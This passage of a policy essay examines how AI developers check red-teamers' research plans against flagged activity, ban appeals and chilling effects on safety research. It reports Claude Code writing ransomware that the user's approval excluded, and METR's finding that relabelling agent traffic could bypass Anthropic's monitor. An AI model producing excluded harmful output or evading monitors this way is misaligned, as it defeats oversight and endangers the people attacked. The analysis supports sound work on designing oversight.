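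Anthropic also requires human review of automated flags by default for members of the programme. It mentions this when explaining why most customers can't join through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't yet support such review. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewers can read the customer's application to join. If they can't, they may have to judge a flagged conversation without knowing what the customer had promised.

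OpenAI makes the application part of the contract in both its biology and cyber programmes, but it defines approved use differently in each. Biology customers may do only the research described in their approved application, while cyber customers may use their access for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes" in general. A biologist who switched from vaccines to diagnostics could therefore fall outside the approved use without doing anything dangerous, but a security team could probably switch from malware analysis to testing its own website and stay within it. Both would have to report the change if it made their application inaccurate. Cyber customers must also tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect that someone is using the access for an unapproved purpose.

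If a safeguard blocks approved security work, OpenAI asks the user to send its support team the exact message, the model, the time and a short, redacted description of the task. The user therefore has to explain the work again. OpenAI doesn't say whether support staff also look up the original application.

A developer can also collect a project description and ignore it in enforcement. Applicants to the AI for Science program tell Anthropic about their team and project, but like other recipients of its research credits, they get no exemption from the usage policy. But Anthropic said that projects under a set of rare disease grants might be eligible for exemptions if they were likely to set off its biology classifiers. The company can evidently exempt a described project, although these grants are for medical research rather than jailbreaking.

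Testers who use OpenRouter submit their plan to OpenRouter, which is an intermediary between them and the developer. OpenRouter says that approving a test allows it to coordinate with providers and keep the account from being flagged, but it doesn't say how much of the plan it passes on. A reviewer at the developer might know only that OpenRouter had approved a test, or might see an attack coming from OpenRouter without knowing that the test was approved.

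One user's experience suggests that a model may do work that the user's approval excludes. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how Helton was blocked in April after asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about settings in the version-control system Git. Within days, Anthropic approved Helton's account for dual-use security work but still excluded ransomware. Claude Code then wrote ransomware for Helton. This was one demonstration under the older version of the programme, and Helton doesn't report whether Anthropic flagged it afterwards. But if the model will do excluded work, the developer has to catch it by reviewing the account.

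Researchers have proposed related checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists registering and reviewing research plans as one way to verify that declared high-risk organisations are obeying limits on AI research. *After the Award* (2026), which concerns academics who receive access to AI models, recommends recording whether the proposed work is still active after a set period, such as 90 days, and who is responsible for people who joined later. These records are meant to show whether awards lead to real use, but they would also help a reviewer notice an outdated plan.

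### Three flagged sessions

In a hypothetical case, a university researcher tells a developer that they will test one model's biology safeguards in June using role-play prompts, and the developer agrees. The developer's classifiers later flag three sessions on the researcher's account.

On June 12, the account sends the model forty versions of a scene in which a character explains how to grow a toxin. The model, subject, method and date all match the researcher's plan. The flag gives the developer almost no new information, because the researcher had said they would send such prompts and a working classifier ought to catch them. The match is a good reason to leave the account alone and not count these prompts toward a suspension, though it doesn't prove that the researcher was the one typing or that they handled the answers safely.

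On June 18, someone using the account asks the same model to write a program that steals saved passwords. The plan doesn't mention cybersecurity, so the developer never agreed to this test. The reason for the request is unclear. The researcher may have found a jailbreak that worked for biology and wanted to know whether it worked elsewhere. Anthropic pays bounties for jailbreaks that work across a wide range of prompts, so this would be a natural thing to try. A colleague may have borrowed the account, or someone may have stolen the key.

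The session may help the reviewer decide. If the password request reuses the toxin scene almost word for word, the researcher is probably testing the jailbreak. If the user names a real company's server and pastes in error messages from a program already running there, the developer should worry much more.

On July 3, the account sends more toxin prompts to the same model. This activity matches the plan except for its date. The study has probably overrun, but it's also possible that the researcher finished in June and someone else is using a key that nobody cancelled. The developer could ask, and should write to a contact named in the plan as well as the account's own email address, since a thief may control the account.

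Professional evaluators also run past their planned time. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigation took six days because OpenAI agreed to extra visits so that the evaluators could clear up questions and fix limitations in earlier drafts of their report.

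### What happens after a mismatch

Developers list what they may do about a mismatch but not what they will try first. Anthropic's letter mentions narrowing or revoking the adjusted safeguards. OpenAI's terms allow it to ask for more documents, add conditions or suspend access. Under both its biology and cyber terms, a customer commits a "material breach" of the contract by failing to report a change to information in the application. If the researcher in the example had signed similar terms and given June 30 as the end date, three extra days of testing could put them in breach.

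A fairer response would depend on which part of the plan the tester had departed from and whether anyone else was in danger. For the July session, the developer could ask for a new end date and let the work continue in the meantime. For the password request, it could block the answer, ask for an explanation, and leave the permission for biology in place. If the developer saw an attack on a real company in the session, it should suspend the account immediately and investigate afterward, even if the account belonged to a well-known researcher.

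### How much a mismatch should raise suspicion

In a second invented example, a developer has enrolled 200 red-teaming accounts, and someone is misusing two of them, either because the applicant lied or because a thief has the key. An account picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of those two.

Red-teamers deliberately send the kind of prompts that classifiers look for, so suppose the classifiers flag all 200 accounts. The chance that a flagged account is misused is still two in 200, or 1%, and the flags don't help the developer decide which accounts to investigate.

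Now suppose that reviewers compare each account with its plan, and that 10% of honest testers and 80% of misused accounts leave their plans at some point. On average, the reviewers will find mismatches on 19.8 of the 198 honest accounts and 1.6 of the two misused ones. The chance that an account with a mismatch is misused is therefore

1.6 ÷ (19.8 + 1.6) = 7.5%.

This improves on 1% enough to help a small team decide where to start, but more than nine in ten of the accounts with a mismatch still belong to honest people. Suspending every account with a mismatch would shut out about 20 honest researchers to stop one or two misused accounts. The developer could instead send each account holder a polite question, which would take about 21 emails.

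An account that stays within its plan becomes slightly less suspicious. On average, 178.2 honest accounts and 0.4 misused ones would do so, which puts the chance that such an account is misused at about 0.2%. The misused accounts in this group are likely to belong to the more careful impostors.

All of these figures depend on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Honest accounts with a mismatch | Misused accounts with a mismatch | Chance that a mismatch means misuse |
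|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 19.8 | 1.6 | 7.5% |
| 30% of honest testers leave their plans | 59.4 | 1.6 | 2.6% |
| 2% of honest testers leave their plans | 4.0 | 1.6 | 29% |
| Only 10% of misused accounts leave their plans | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 20 of the 200 accounts are misused | 18 | 16 | 47% |

If impostors follow their plans as faithfully as honest testers do, comparing activity with the plan doesn't help detect them, and the chance of misuse stays at 1%. That chance also depends heavily on the number of misused accounts, which developers haven't published for any programme that admits testers.

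The developer can reduce how often honest testers leave their plans by making the plans easy to update. Each remaining mismatch then deserves more attention. In the table, cutting the share of honest testers who leave their plans from 10% to 2% raises the chance that a mismatch is misuse from 7.5% to 29%, without any improvement to the classifiers.

A mismatch is also more useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose that a login from an unfamiliar country appears on 5% of honest accounts and 50% of misused ones, and that such logins are unrelated to whether a tester leaves the plan. Among the accounts with a mismatch in the original example, about one honest account and 0.8 misused ones would also have such a login. The chance of misuse would then be about 45%. That would justify a temporary hold and a phone call, though slightly more than half of the people called would be honest.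 Real signals overlap more than this, since a researcher who travels to a conference may log in from abroad and try out an idea they heard there.

### When the plan has to change

Good testers often have to depart from the plan to follow up on surprises. Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about embedded assessments, arguing that a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from pursuing an unexpected but important finding, and that it is hard to know how long a review needs before the evaluators understand the system.

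One alternative they discuss is to continue until the evaluators have completed agreed tests or gathered enough evidence, perhaps with a maximum duration. A red-teamer's plan could set its end the same way, for example by running until the tester has tried all 40 biology questions with both methods, but no later than July 31. The July session in the invented example would then have matched the plan.

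In security testing, rules of engagement exist partly to prevent such disputes. NIST, the US standards agency, defines them in *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties set before the test begins. They give the team authority to carry out the defined activities without asking for permission again. Approvals from Anthropic and OpenAI provide less certainty because the developer can narrow or withdraw them during the work.

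Rules of engagement may also impose duties on the party under test. Microsoft's *Rules of Engagement*, written for security reviews of applications, require the team that requested the review to stop its web firewall from blocking traffic automatically. The team must also disable tools such as fail2ban, which blocks addresses that appear to be attacking, and leave the running application unchanged during the test. A red-teamer using an ordinary AI account has none of these protections, and the safeguards may tighten partway through the study.

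An AI developer would need to make some changes to Microsoft's rules before using them. Microsoft wants to stop automatic blocking from slowing down the reviewer, but a red-teamer may be studying the blocking itself. In that case, the developer should leave the classifiers at their normal settings but not tighten the safeguards in response to the resulting flags or count those flags toward a ban. The developer also can't reasonably promise to leave a model unchanged for a month if it discovers a dangerous flaw, since millions of people may be using that model, but it could at least tell the tester when it has changed something.

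Research ethics has a more developed way of handling changes. Under the Common Rule, the US rules for research on human subjects, scientists normally need an ethics board's approval before they change an approved study. Boards can use a faster procedure for minor changes, and scientists can make a change without waiting for approval when it is necessary to protect participants from an immediate hazard.

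A developer could treat changes to a red-teaming plan similarly. Running the same biology prompts for three more days would be a minor change that required only a notice from the tester. A move into cybersecurity would need a new decision, because it involves different risks and probably different reviewers. A tester whose agent unexpectedly reached a real company's server should stop the test at once and report the incident, whatever the plan said. The comparison with ethics boards is weak in one respect, which is that the developer would be approving changes to a test of its own model, while an ethics board isn't the subject of the studies it approves.

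Existing programmes only partly cover changes to a research plan. Anthropic doesn't allow applicants to the Cyber Verification Program to edit an application after submitting it. Members can add colleagues without reapplying, but in the two higher tiers these must come from the team named in the application. Members need separate approval to offer customers another service built on this access. OpenAI doesn't say whether customers who report a change should wait for an answer before continuing, or how long an answer might take. OpenRouter doesn't describe any way to amend an approved test. A tester who finds an unexpected weakness has to guess whether following it up would put their account at risk.

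### Plans that fit anything

The easiest way for a tester to avoid a mismatch is to write a vague plan. If the researcher in the example had proposed to "study the safety of AI models this year", all three flagged sessions would have fitted the plan, but so would almost anything a criminal might do. Honest researchers have good reason to write broad plans, which leave room for new ideas and protect them from a technical breach. A developer that wants specific plans therefore has to let testers depart from them without penalty.

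Some people describe their research vaguely because they have something to hide. In one of the five biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, a scientist redesigning toxins wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude's help and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins imprecise. In the chikungunya case, the original grant application sought mutations that would enhance the virus, but later documents from the same research emphasised a loss of function when describing the changes to it. A reviewer who relied on the applicants' wording could have missed what worried Anthropic.

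A detailed research plan doesn't prove that the applicant is honest. Claude drafted a poxvirus grant application for one customer in about an hour, including a central hypothesis, an experimental design, doses, statistical plans and contingency strategies. An impostor could get an equally thorough red-teaming plan just as quickly. A developer therefore needs to confirm the applicant's name and institution with someone other than the applicant.

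A developer can still detect a false purpose by comparing it with the rest of the account's activity. Anthropic describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to look for German-made magnetometers, instruments that measure magnetic fields, through a distributor in China. The manager claimed the customer wanted them for civilian biomedical work, but also had Claude write briefings for their director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic says each request looked mundane on its own. The comparison worked because the manager discussed the real purpose on the monitored account, which a more careful person would have avoided.

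People can also describe their work truthfully without knowing what it is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If one of them had submitted a research plan, their activity might have matched it. Such cases are probably rare among people who jailbreak chatbots, but they show why Anthropic also looks at the institution behind a project.

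### Connecting the permission to the prompts

Prompts don't show whether a user is authorised to run a penetration test, so the research plan could name the target's owner, and the reviewer could call the owner to check. This takes time, and the reviewer has to get the phone number from a source the applicant doesn't control.

Tests of the developer's own model should be easier to verify, because the developer already knows whether it agreed to them. But the person reviewing the flag needs to see the record of that agreement. A company that keeps applications and flagged conversations in separate systems could ban a tester it had approved a month earlier.

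A developer could give each approved red-teaming plan its own label, so that anyone reviewing a flagged prompt with that label could see the plan. The researcher's ordinary work would stay unlabelled. OpenAI already has similar controls, which let customers turn on Daybreak for particular projects and let software specify the relevant access tier in an individual request. Charnock and colleagues suggest tagging evaluators' traffic during embedded assessments so that the developer can filter the resulting alerts.

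But filtering out alerts by label creates a new weakness. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that the company's monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing one setting could relabel an AI agent's traffic and let it avoid the monitor completely. If a "researcher" label turned off monitoring, thieves would look for accounts that had one. It would be safer to keep the monitoring on and use the label only to show the reviewer which plan to read.

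### What a plan gives away

A tester who discloses more makes it easier to check activity against the plan, but also gives the developer more information about a test that may embarrass it. Suppose a laboratory tells the developer that it will try jailbreaks in Swahili in June. An engineer who reads this in May might decide to fix the model's handling of Swahili first. That would be honest and would benefit Swahili speakers, but the laboratory would then be studying a model that the developer had prepared for the test, and its results could make the safeguards look better than they were in other neglected languages.

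Charnock and colleagues consider unannounced spot checks for embedded assessments, with the evaluator choosing the date. An ordinary account holder can't surprise the developer this way and also expect advance permission, but they can leave details out of their research plan that a reviewer doesn't need. In the invented example, the developer could judge all three sessions from the account, model, general subject, broad method and dates, without seeing the biology questions or the text of the role-play scene.

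A tester could also commit to the exact prompts without revealing them. Before testing, they would put the prompts in a file and send the developer its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a classifier later flagged the account, the tester could hand over the file, and the reviewer could recompute the hash to confirm that the prompts hadn't changed. This wouldn't stop an automatic suspension, but it would give an honest tester evidence of what they had planned.

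A dishonest tester could prepare a dozen plans, send a code for each, and later reveal only the one that fitted the flagged activity. To prevent this, the developer would have to accept only one code per project, or an outside body could hold the full plan and release it only in a dispute.

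## Mistaken flags, appeals and research not done

Most appeals against Anthropic bans fail. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported that in the first half of the year it had banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) gave much smaller figures for the second half of 2025. The table compares the two periods.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
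|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned bans | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans, a success rate of just under 3%. The number of bans later rose almost eightfold. Banned users were about as likely to appeal as before, but the success rate tripled.

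Anthropic doesn't explain the jump. Its classifiers may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at spotting them. Anthropic may also have wrongly banned thousands of people because of a single faulty rule, then reinstated them all when it noticed the fault.

### From overturned bans to mistaken bans

Nobody can calculate the error rate, the share of all bans that were wrong, from these figures. Assuming Anthropic's reviewers judged every appeal correctly, the rate in early 2026 was 0.37% if all the unappealed bans were justified, and 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts, if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

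The true figure is probably nearer the low end, because an honest customer who has lost months of work has much more reason to appeal than a spammer with a thousand accounts does. But some honest people switch to another company's chatbot instead of appealing, and appeal figures don't include them.

Reviewers make mistakes too. They may reject a good appeal, or reinstate someone whose offence was real but minor. Appeals also take time, so some appeals from early 2026 must concern bans from 2025, and some people banned in June will have appealed in July.

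Social media companies have a longer record of appeals, but it also needs to be read with caution. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, found in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in most disputes over suspended accounts, the platforms couldn't or wouldn't supply the content it needed to judge the case. Many of its rulings therefore favour the user by default, and these don't prove that the suspensions were mistaken.

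The platforms' own appeal systems reverse far more decisions than Anthropic's does. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally since the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply. The comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic makes fewer mistakes or is harder to persuade, particularly since the platforms' decisions include deleted posts as well as closed accounts.

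Anthropic's total also combines bans for breaking the usage policy, breaking the terms of service, and using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Someone banned for their location will usually lose an appeal, but that doesn't show whether a classifier can recognise a cyberattack. The total counts accounts, not people, so one person who keeps coming back under new names adds a ban each time.

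These figures include no separate count of researchers. If Anthropic had wrongly banned 1,000 red-teamers in the first half of 2026, which would be a disaster for the field, they would make up one in 11,400 banned accounts. Even if all of them had appealed and won, they would account for only 2.4% of overturned bans, and an outsider reading the report could not notice them.

An Anthropic reviewer might not count a red-teamer's ban as a mistake. An appeal can correct a factual error, such as a classifier flagging a biology student's homework as a weapons project. But when a red-teamer jailbreaks Claude without permission, the flag is accurate and the usage policy forbids what they did. A reviewer who upholds the ban has applied the rules correctly, and the research still stops. A developer could therefore report a very low error rate while shutting out most independent testers of its models.

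### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI publishes no total comparable to Anthropic's. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for the first half of 2026 on government requests for user data and on child-safety reports, but no overall figures for bans or appeals. The page also links to OpenAI's reports under the Digital Services Act.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the accompanying spreadsheets, where OpenAI reports on complaints. The spreadsheets cover people in the EU who use ChatGPT, its search feature, custom versions of ChatGPT, the developer forum or the video generator Sora 1. The list doesn't include the API, which many red-teamers use.

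OpenAI also records warnings in the same category as suspensions, so dividing successful complaints by suspensions would mix people who lost access with people who only got a warning. If OpenAI takes two actions over one piece of content, it counts both.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is also narrow, covering only parts of the Claude.ai chat service from May to December 2025.

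OpenAI said in its EU report for 2024 that trained staff typically judged the individual violations that could lead to a closed account, and that a human agent reviewed appeals. But an automated system tracked each account's violations, sent the warnings, and could act on repeated misuse. Software may therefore have decided when an account had too many violations, even if a person had judged each one. The report predates the account-wide checks that OpenAI introduced in 2026, so it is weak evidence of how the company handles a flagged account now.

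### Suspensions during research, up to 2024

The best-known record of researchers losing accounts is in the 2024 safe-harbour paper. Longpre and colleagues write that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often. They withhold the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity. That is a fair reason, but readers can't tell how many suspensions there were, what the researchers had been testing, or whether they got their accounts back.

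They do describe the case of an artist who found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", meaning it produced images very close to copyrighted ones. Midjourney suspended the artist's account repeatedly, without warning or justification. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and found it hard to open new accounts because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

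The artist, Reid Southen, co-wrote the safe-harbour paper. His account is therefore first-hand, but he has an interest in the outcome. The research concerned copyright, where a finding could lead to a lawsuit against the company, so the case may be weak evidence of how a developer treats someone who reports a biology jailbreak.

Longpre and colleagues also accuse Midjourney of changing its terms to discourage such research. In the new terms, the company warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." On its face the clause is about infringement rather than research, but someone who deliberately generates a copyrighted character to show that it's possible could reasonably worry about it.

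Later writers have repeated these cases, which can make them look better supported than they are. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, cites Longpre and colleagues for the suspensions at all four companies. It adds that Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund, but the footnote cites a news story from January 2023, a year before Southen published the findings. Harrington and Vermeulen's study and the one by Longpre and colleagues should count as one source on how many researchers lost access.

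### Disputed bans in 2026

In 2026, several people complained on OpenAI's community forum that the company had closed their accounts for "Cyber Abuse". Their posts describe plausible mistakes, but nobody outside OpenAI can check most of them.

In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs, describes pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them. Many of the résumés mentioned penetration testing and exploit development, because the candidates had done that work for clients. OpenAI closed the account, then rejected the appeal with a standard message and said it would consider no more requests.

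Because other users had quoted the same sentence, the recruiter concluded that no person had read the appeal, but someone who reads a case carefully may still send a form letter. A forum staff member then moved the matter to a private support ticket and closed the thread, so the outcome isn't public.

If the story is accurate, words about attacks triggered a classifier even though the task involved no attack. A researcher who asks ChatGPT to summarise fifty papers on jailbreaking could have the same problem without testing anything.

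*Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* (2026) describes how a user lost a paid account on June 21. The user's team was building a commercial app and says it had used Codex to scan the app and its servers for weaknesses. OpenAI rejected the appeal. Whether the flag was mistaken depends on who owned the servers, which the post can't prove.

OpenAI appears to have admitted to some mistakes. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked about a rumoured bug that had closed accounts, and complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation. Someone apparently from OpenAI's support staff replied, confirming that a "known issue" had wrongly deactivated some accounts and that OpenAI had since fixed it. They didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether the bug had anything to do with cybersecurity.

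This is the strongest evidence of wrongful bans among the forum cases because it doesn't depend on the account holder's word, although the claim that appeals were rejected does. If that claim is right, OpenAI rejected appeals against bans it later recognised as errors, and any statistics would count those bans as correct decisions.

### Losing trusted access

Other complaints concern Trusted Access for Cyber, the OpenAI programme now called Daybreak. On August 10, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described how OpenAI was expanding the programme while many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. About nine days later, some members found they had lost access.

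In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a forum user reports losing this access without an email or warning after having it for more than a month. According to the user, support blamed a technical issue affecting a limited number of people and recommended applying again. The user reapplied and received a system message that their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

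Two other people in the thread reported the same thing. One had been using the Daybreak Blue model in Codex until the day before. The other exchanged more than twenty messages with an AI support agent, changed security settings and verified again. This person then learned that support could not change the account's status or say what it was.

All of this comes from the three users themselves, including the explanation about a technical issue, which one of them relayed from a private conversation with support. Their stories agree with each other and with OpenAI's statement that support staff can't override a failed identity check. But OpenAI may have found a reason to exclude one or more of them that it wouldn't discuss. A thread with three complaints also can't show how many members lost access.

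Someone halfway through a project might care less about the cause than the result. The first user had passed the identity check and, as far as anyone knows, followed the rules, but ended up worse off after doing what support recommended.

The people in these 2026 cases were recruiting, securing their own software or doing defensive work, and none described themselves as red-teaming an AI model. The cases are still relevant to red-teamers, because OpenAI's monitoring and appeals process applies to them too and their prompts look more suspicious. But the cases don't show how often OpenAI bans people for testing its models. Forum complaints also come only from people who think OpenAI treated them badly, and OpenAI can't respond fully in public without revealing what was in a user's account.

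### How fear could stop a study

A ban most obviously harms the person who loses the account, but it may do more harm when others hear about it and decide not to run a test. This is the chilling effect, in which researchers drop, narrow or don't publish legitimate work because they fear a penalty.

The claim that account monitoring deters independent testing is causal, and it holds only if several things are true. A researcher must believe they could lose their access by running a test, and that belief must change what they do when they would otherwise probably have run it. The public loses something only if nobody else does the same work soon afterwards.

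The belief is understandable because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, researchers need the same accounts for other work. Someone planning a jailbreak study that will take ten working days might guess that it has a 2% chance of ending in a ban, and that a ban would set back the rest of their research by 60 working days. The expected delay is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 days, which is unlikely to put them off. If they guess 20% instead, the expected delay is 12 days, which is longer than the study itself.

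Developers don't publish their thresholds, so the researcher can hardly tell whether the risk is 2% or 20%. A cautious person will assume 20%. If ten people share the account and each would lose 60 days, even a 2% risk means an expected loss of 12 days across the group. A professor whose group shares an account might therefore veto a study that a student with a personal account would happily run.

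Vague explanations and uncertain appeals make a ban more harmful. A researcher who doesn't know which prompts caused the ban can't avoid sending similar ones later. Anthropic publishes figures on appeals but not decision times, so the evidence that appeals are slow is weaker than the evidence that they usually fail. Still, even a successful appeal could come too late for a doctoral student with a conference deadline in three weeks.

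### What researchers told the 2024 studies

Longpre et al. based their account of the chilling effect on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who evaluate and red-team AI models. They report that many researchers wait until someone else has tried a type of test, then copy the limits of that earlier work. Some choose safer subjects, such as a model's text rather than its images, or mild prompts rather than offensive ones.

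Researchers in these discussions were also unsure what they could publish. Some shared their findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce and delays public warnings. Others had the strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes.

In a conference talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) added that researchers without connections to the leading labs fear losing their accounts, but may also want jobs at those labs and worry that an unwelcome study will count against them. The worry about jobs would remain even if every developer promised never to close a researcher's account.

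Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a serious problem with their sample, which includes only people who chose to do safety research and leaves out anyone who gave up because of the rules. The discussions therefore probably understate the effect. But the participants were the authors and their colleagues, who were campaigning for better protection, and researchers who had never worried about a ban had less reason to take part. This would make fear look more common than it is. There's no way to tell from the discussions which bias is larger.

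About 350 researchers signed the open letter that accompanied the campaign. This is good evidence that many people in the field wanted protection, but researchers could sign without having abandoned a study. The signatories were at least willing to criticise the developers under their own names, although that is much less risky than jailbreaking a model on an account they need.

Harrington and Vermeulen used a more formal method, combining desk research with interviews of outside researchers who knew about AI models or about access programmes for technology research, mostly in March and April 2024. They examined six developers and concluded that enforcement could hinder the discovery of flaws, and that developers' promises not to sue might not be enough to prevent a chilling effect. This supports the view that enforcement can deter research, but the study wasn't designed to estimate how many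 researchers had changed their plans or how many tests were never run as a result.

Fear of a lawsuit is a separate deterrent from fear of a ban. Longpre and colleagues mention that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A researcher who read about that dispute might avoid a test even on a spare account they wouldn't mind losing.

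### What the policies told researchers

The 2024 studies are more reliable when they compare written policies, because anyone could check those. Longpre and colleagues examined seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

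The companies that had promised not to sue researchers mostly covered traditional security flaws rather than jailbreaks, and this is still true of Anthropic's promise. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, though the authors thought the promise's scope was still unclear.

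Harrington and Vermeulen left out Meta because its model was open-weight. They found that all of the other six companies except Cohere explained at least some of their monitoring. OpenAI and Inflection gave the most detail about their moderation systems and human reviewers.

Parts of this comparison are out of date. Anthropic now takes appeals and publishes how many it receives, which puts it ahead of OpenAI on that point. The comparison still helps explain why researchers in 2024 found it hard to predict what would happen to them. It doesn't cover how often a company enforced its rules, and a strict policy may deter very few people once they realise that nobody enforces it.

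### Other reasons to choose a different test

Researchers who fear a ban can move to open-weight models. Longpre and colleagues say fear of bans was one reason Meta's Llama models were popular among red-teamers. If many researchers switched for this reason, the most widely used products would get less scrutiny than their popularity deserves.

But a team that wasn't worried about bans might well have chosen Llama too. A researcher who downloads a model can examine its internal workings and keep the same version throughout a study, while a company may change a closed model partway through. Testing a closed model thousands of times can also be expensive, as Harrington and Vermeulen found.

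OpenAI's models were the other popular choice. They were powerful, widely used and available through an API, although the company's terms prohibited jailbreaking. Longpre and colleagues describe many researchers as "tentative" about red-teaming them, but also list a long series of published attacks. A chilling effect evidently didn't stop researchers from testing closed models, although it may have changed who tested them and which subjects they picked.

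Researchers may avoid a subject because of the terms of their funding, which can look like fear of losing an account. Harrington and Vermeulen write that several companies donated computing resources to the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares them with academics. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic also gave credits, but not for research on model safety. An academic who relied on Anthropic's credits would have had to avoid red teaming Claude even if they had no fear of losing their account.

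Longpre says in the talk that academics sometimes rush to post a finding on social media before a rival does. The number of published jailbreaks may therefore be affected by some researchers publishing too early, as well as by others staying quiet out of fear.

Refusals are another confounder, because a researcher may abandon a project when the model refuses to do the work, rather than out of fear. Researchers who stopped for either reason would say yes if asked only whether safeguards had "limited their work", and whoever ran the survey could easily report every yes as a chilling effect.

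### Few known bans

Very few researchers are known to have lost their accounts, which is the obvious reply to the campaigners. The 2024 studies give this reply some support. Longpre and colleagues call OpenAI's enforcement "often lax", and Harrington and Vermeulen say that enforcement rates "seem to be quite low". If developers hardly ever ban red-teamers, the fear of losing an account may be mistaken, and the best remedy may be to tell researchers so.

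The reply counts against the idea that developers were systematically hunting down their critics. It counts less against the chilling effect, because a deterrent can work without anyone being punished. Bans would likely be rare if researchers were unafraid and developers tolerated them, but also if researchers were so afraid that they stopped testing.

The count of known bans is also too low by an unknown amount. Longpre and colleagues kept most of their cases anonymous, and researchers who hope to recover an account or work at the company have reason to stay quiet.

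The evidence is also dated, because both studies were done before OpenAI introduced account-wide checks and before Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold. Most of the newly banned accounts probably have nothing to do with research, but a red-teamer who relied on lax enforcement in 2024 would be unwise to expect it now. Developers have also added ways to get permission since then, which has probably reassured some people, mainly in cybersecurity and biology.

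It's reasonable to believe that fear has changed some researchers' plans, because researchers have described this happening in their own field and it fits their incentives. The size of the effect is unknown, and the evidence would look much the same whether fear had prevented 2% of red-teaming studies or 30%.

### Measuring the research that didn't happen

Developers could answer part of the question from records they already have. Anthropic knows who received its research credits and who joined its jailbreak bounty. It could publish how many of those people it flagged, warned, restricted and banned in a year, how many appealed, how long the decisions took and how many appeals succeeded. These totals would not identify anyone or help an attacker. Most people would be reassured if Anthropic had banned three of 2,000 funded researchers, while 200 bans would vindicate the campaigners.

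These figures would cover actual penalties but not researchers' fear of them, which would require a survey. A good survey would start from a list that doesn't depend on the campaign, such as everyone who published on AI safety or security at certain conferences, plus doctoral students and people who have left the field. It would ask each person to name a specific study they dropped or changed in the past year, and then ask why. The answer choices should include cost, refusals, ethical doubts and lack of time as well as fear of a ban. The survey should also ask whether another team later did the same study.

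Policy changes provide another test. For example, OpenAI's promise not to sue academics who study model safety began in early 2024. An economist could count red-teaming studies of OpenAI's models before and after that date, then compare the change with that for a company that made no such promise. Because the promise covered lawsuits but not bans, this would help separate the fear of being sued from the fear of being banned. New models would complicate the comparison, because researchers rush to study the latest releases.

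The most convincing evidence of how much the threat of a ban deters red-teaming would come from an experiment. Anthropic could choose 400 successful applicants for credits and promise a random 200 of them, in writing, that they won't lose their accounts for tests within their research plans. If 30% of that group then red-teamed Claude, compared with 20% of the others, the estimated deterrent effect would be 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Anthropic would need more people to detect a smaller effect.

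In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied special versions of their APIs that wouldn't ban participants for inappropriate prompts during a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Participants worked on secure laptops, and the organisers had a process for reporting what they found. The event had no comparison group, so it couldn't show what the same people would have tried on their own accounts.

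An experiment with credits would miss people who are too worried to apply. To include them, Anthropic could advertise the promise at some universities and not others, again chosen at random, and count the red-teaming proposals from each.

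## What the developer learns from a tester's data

A researcher might hold back a test because of what the developer would learn from it, even with a written promise that they won't lose their account. Anyone testing a closed model has to send the questions to the company being tested, which can read the answers before the tester has analysed them.

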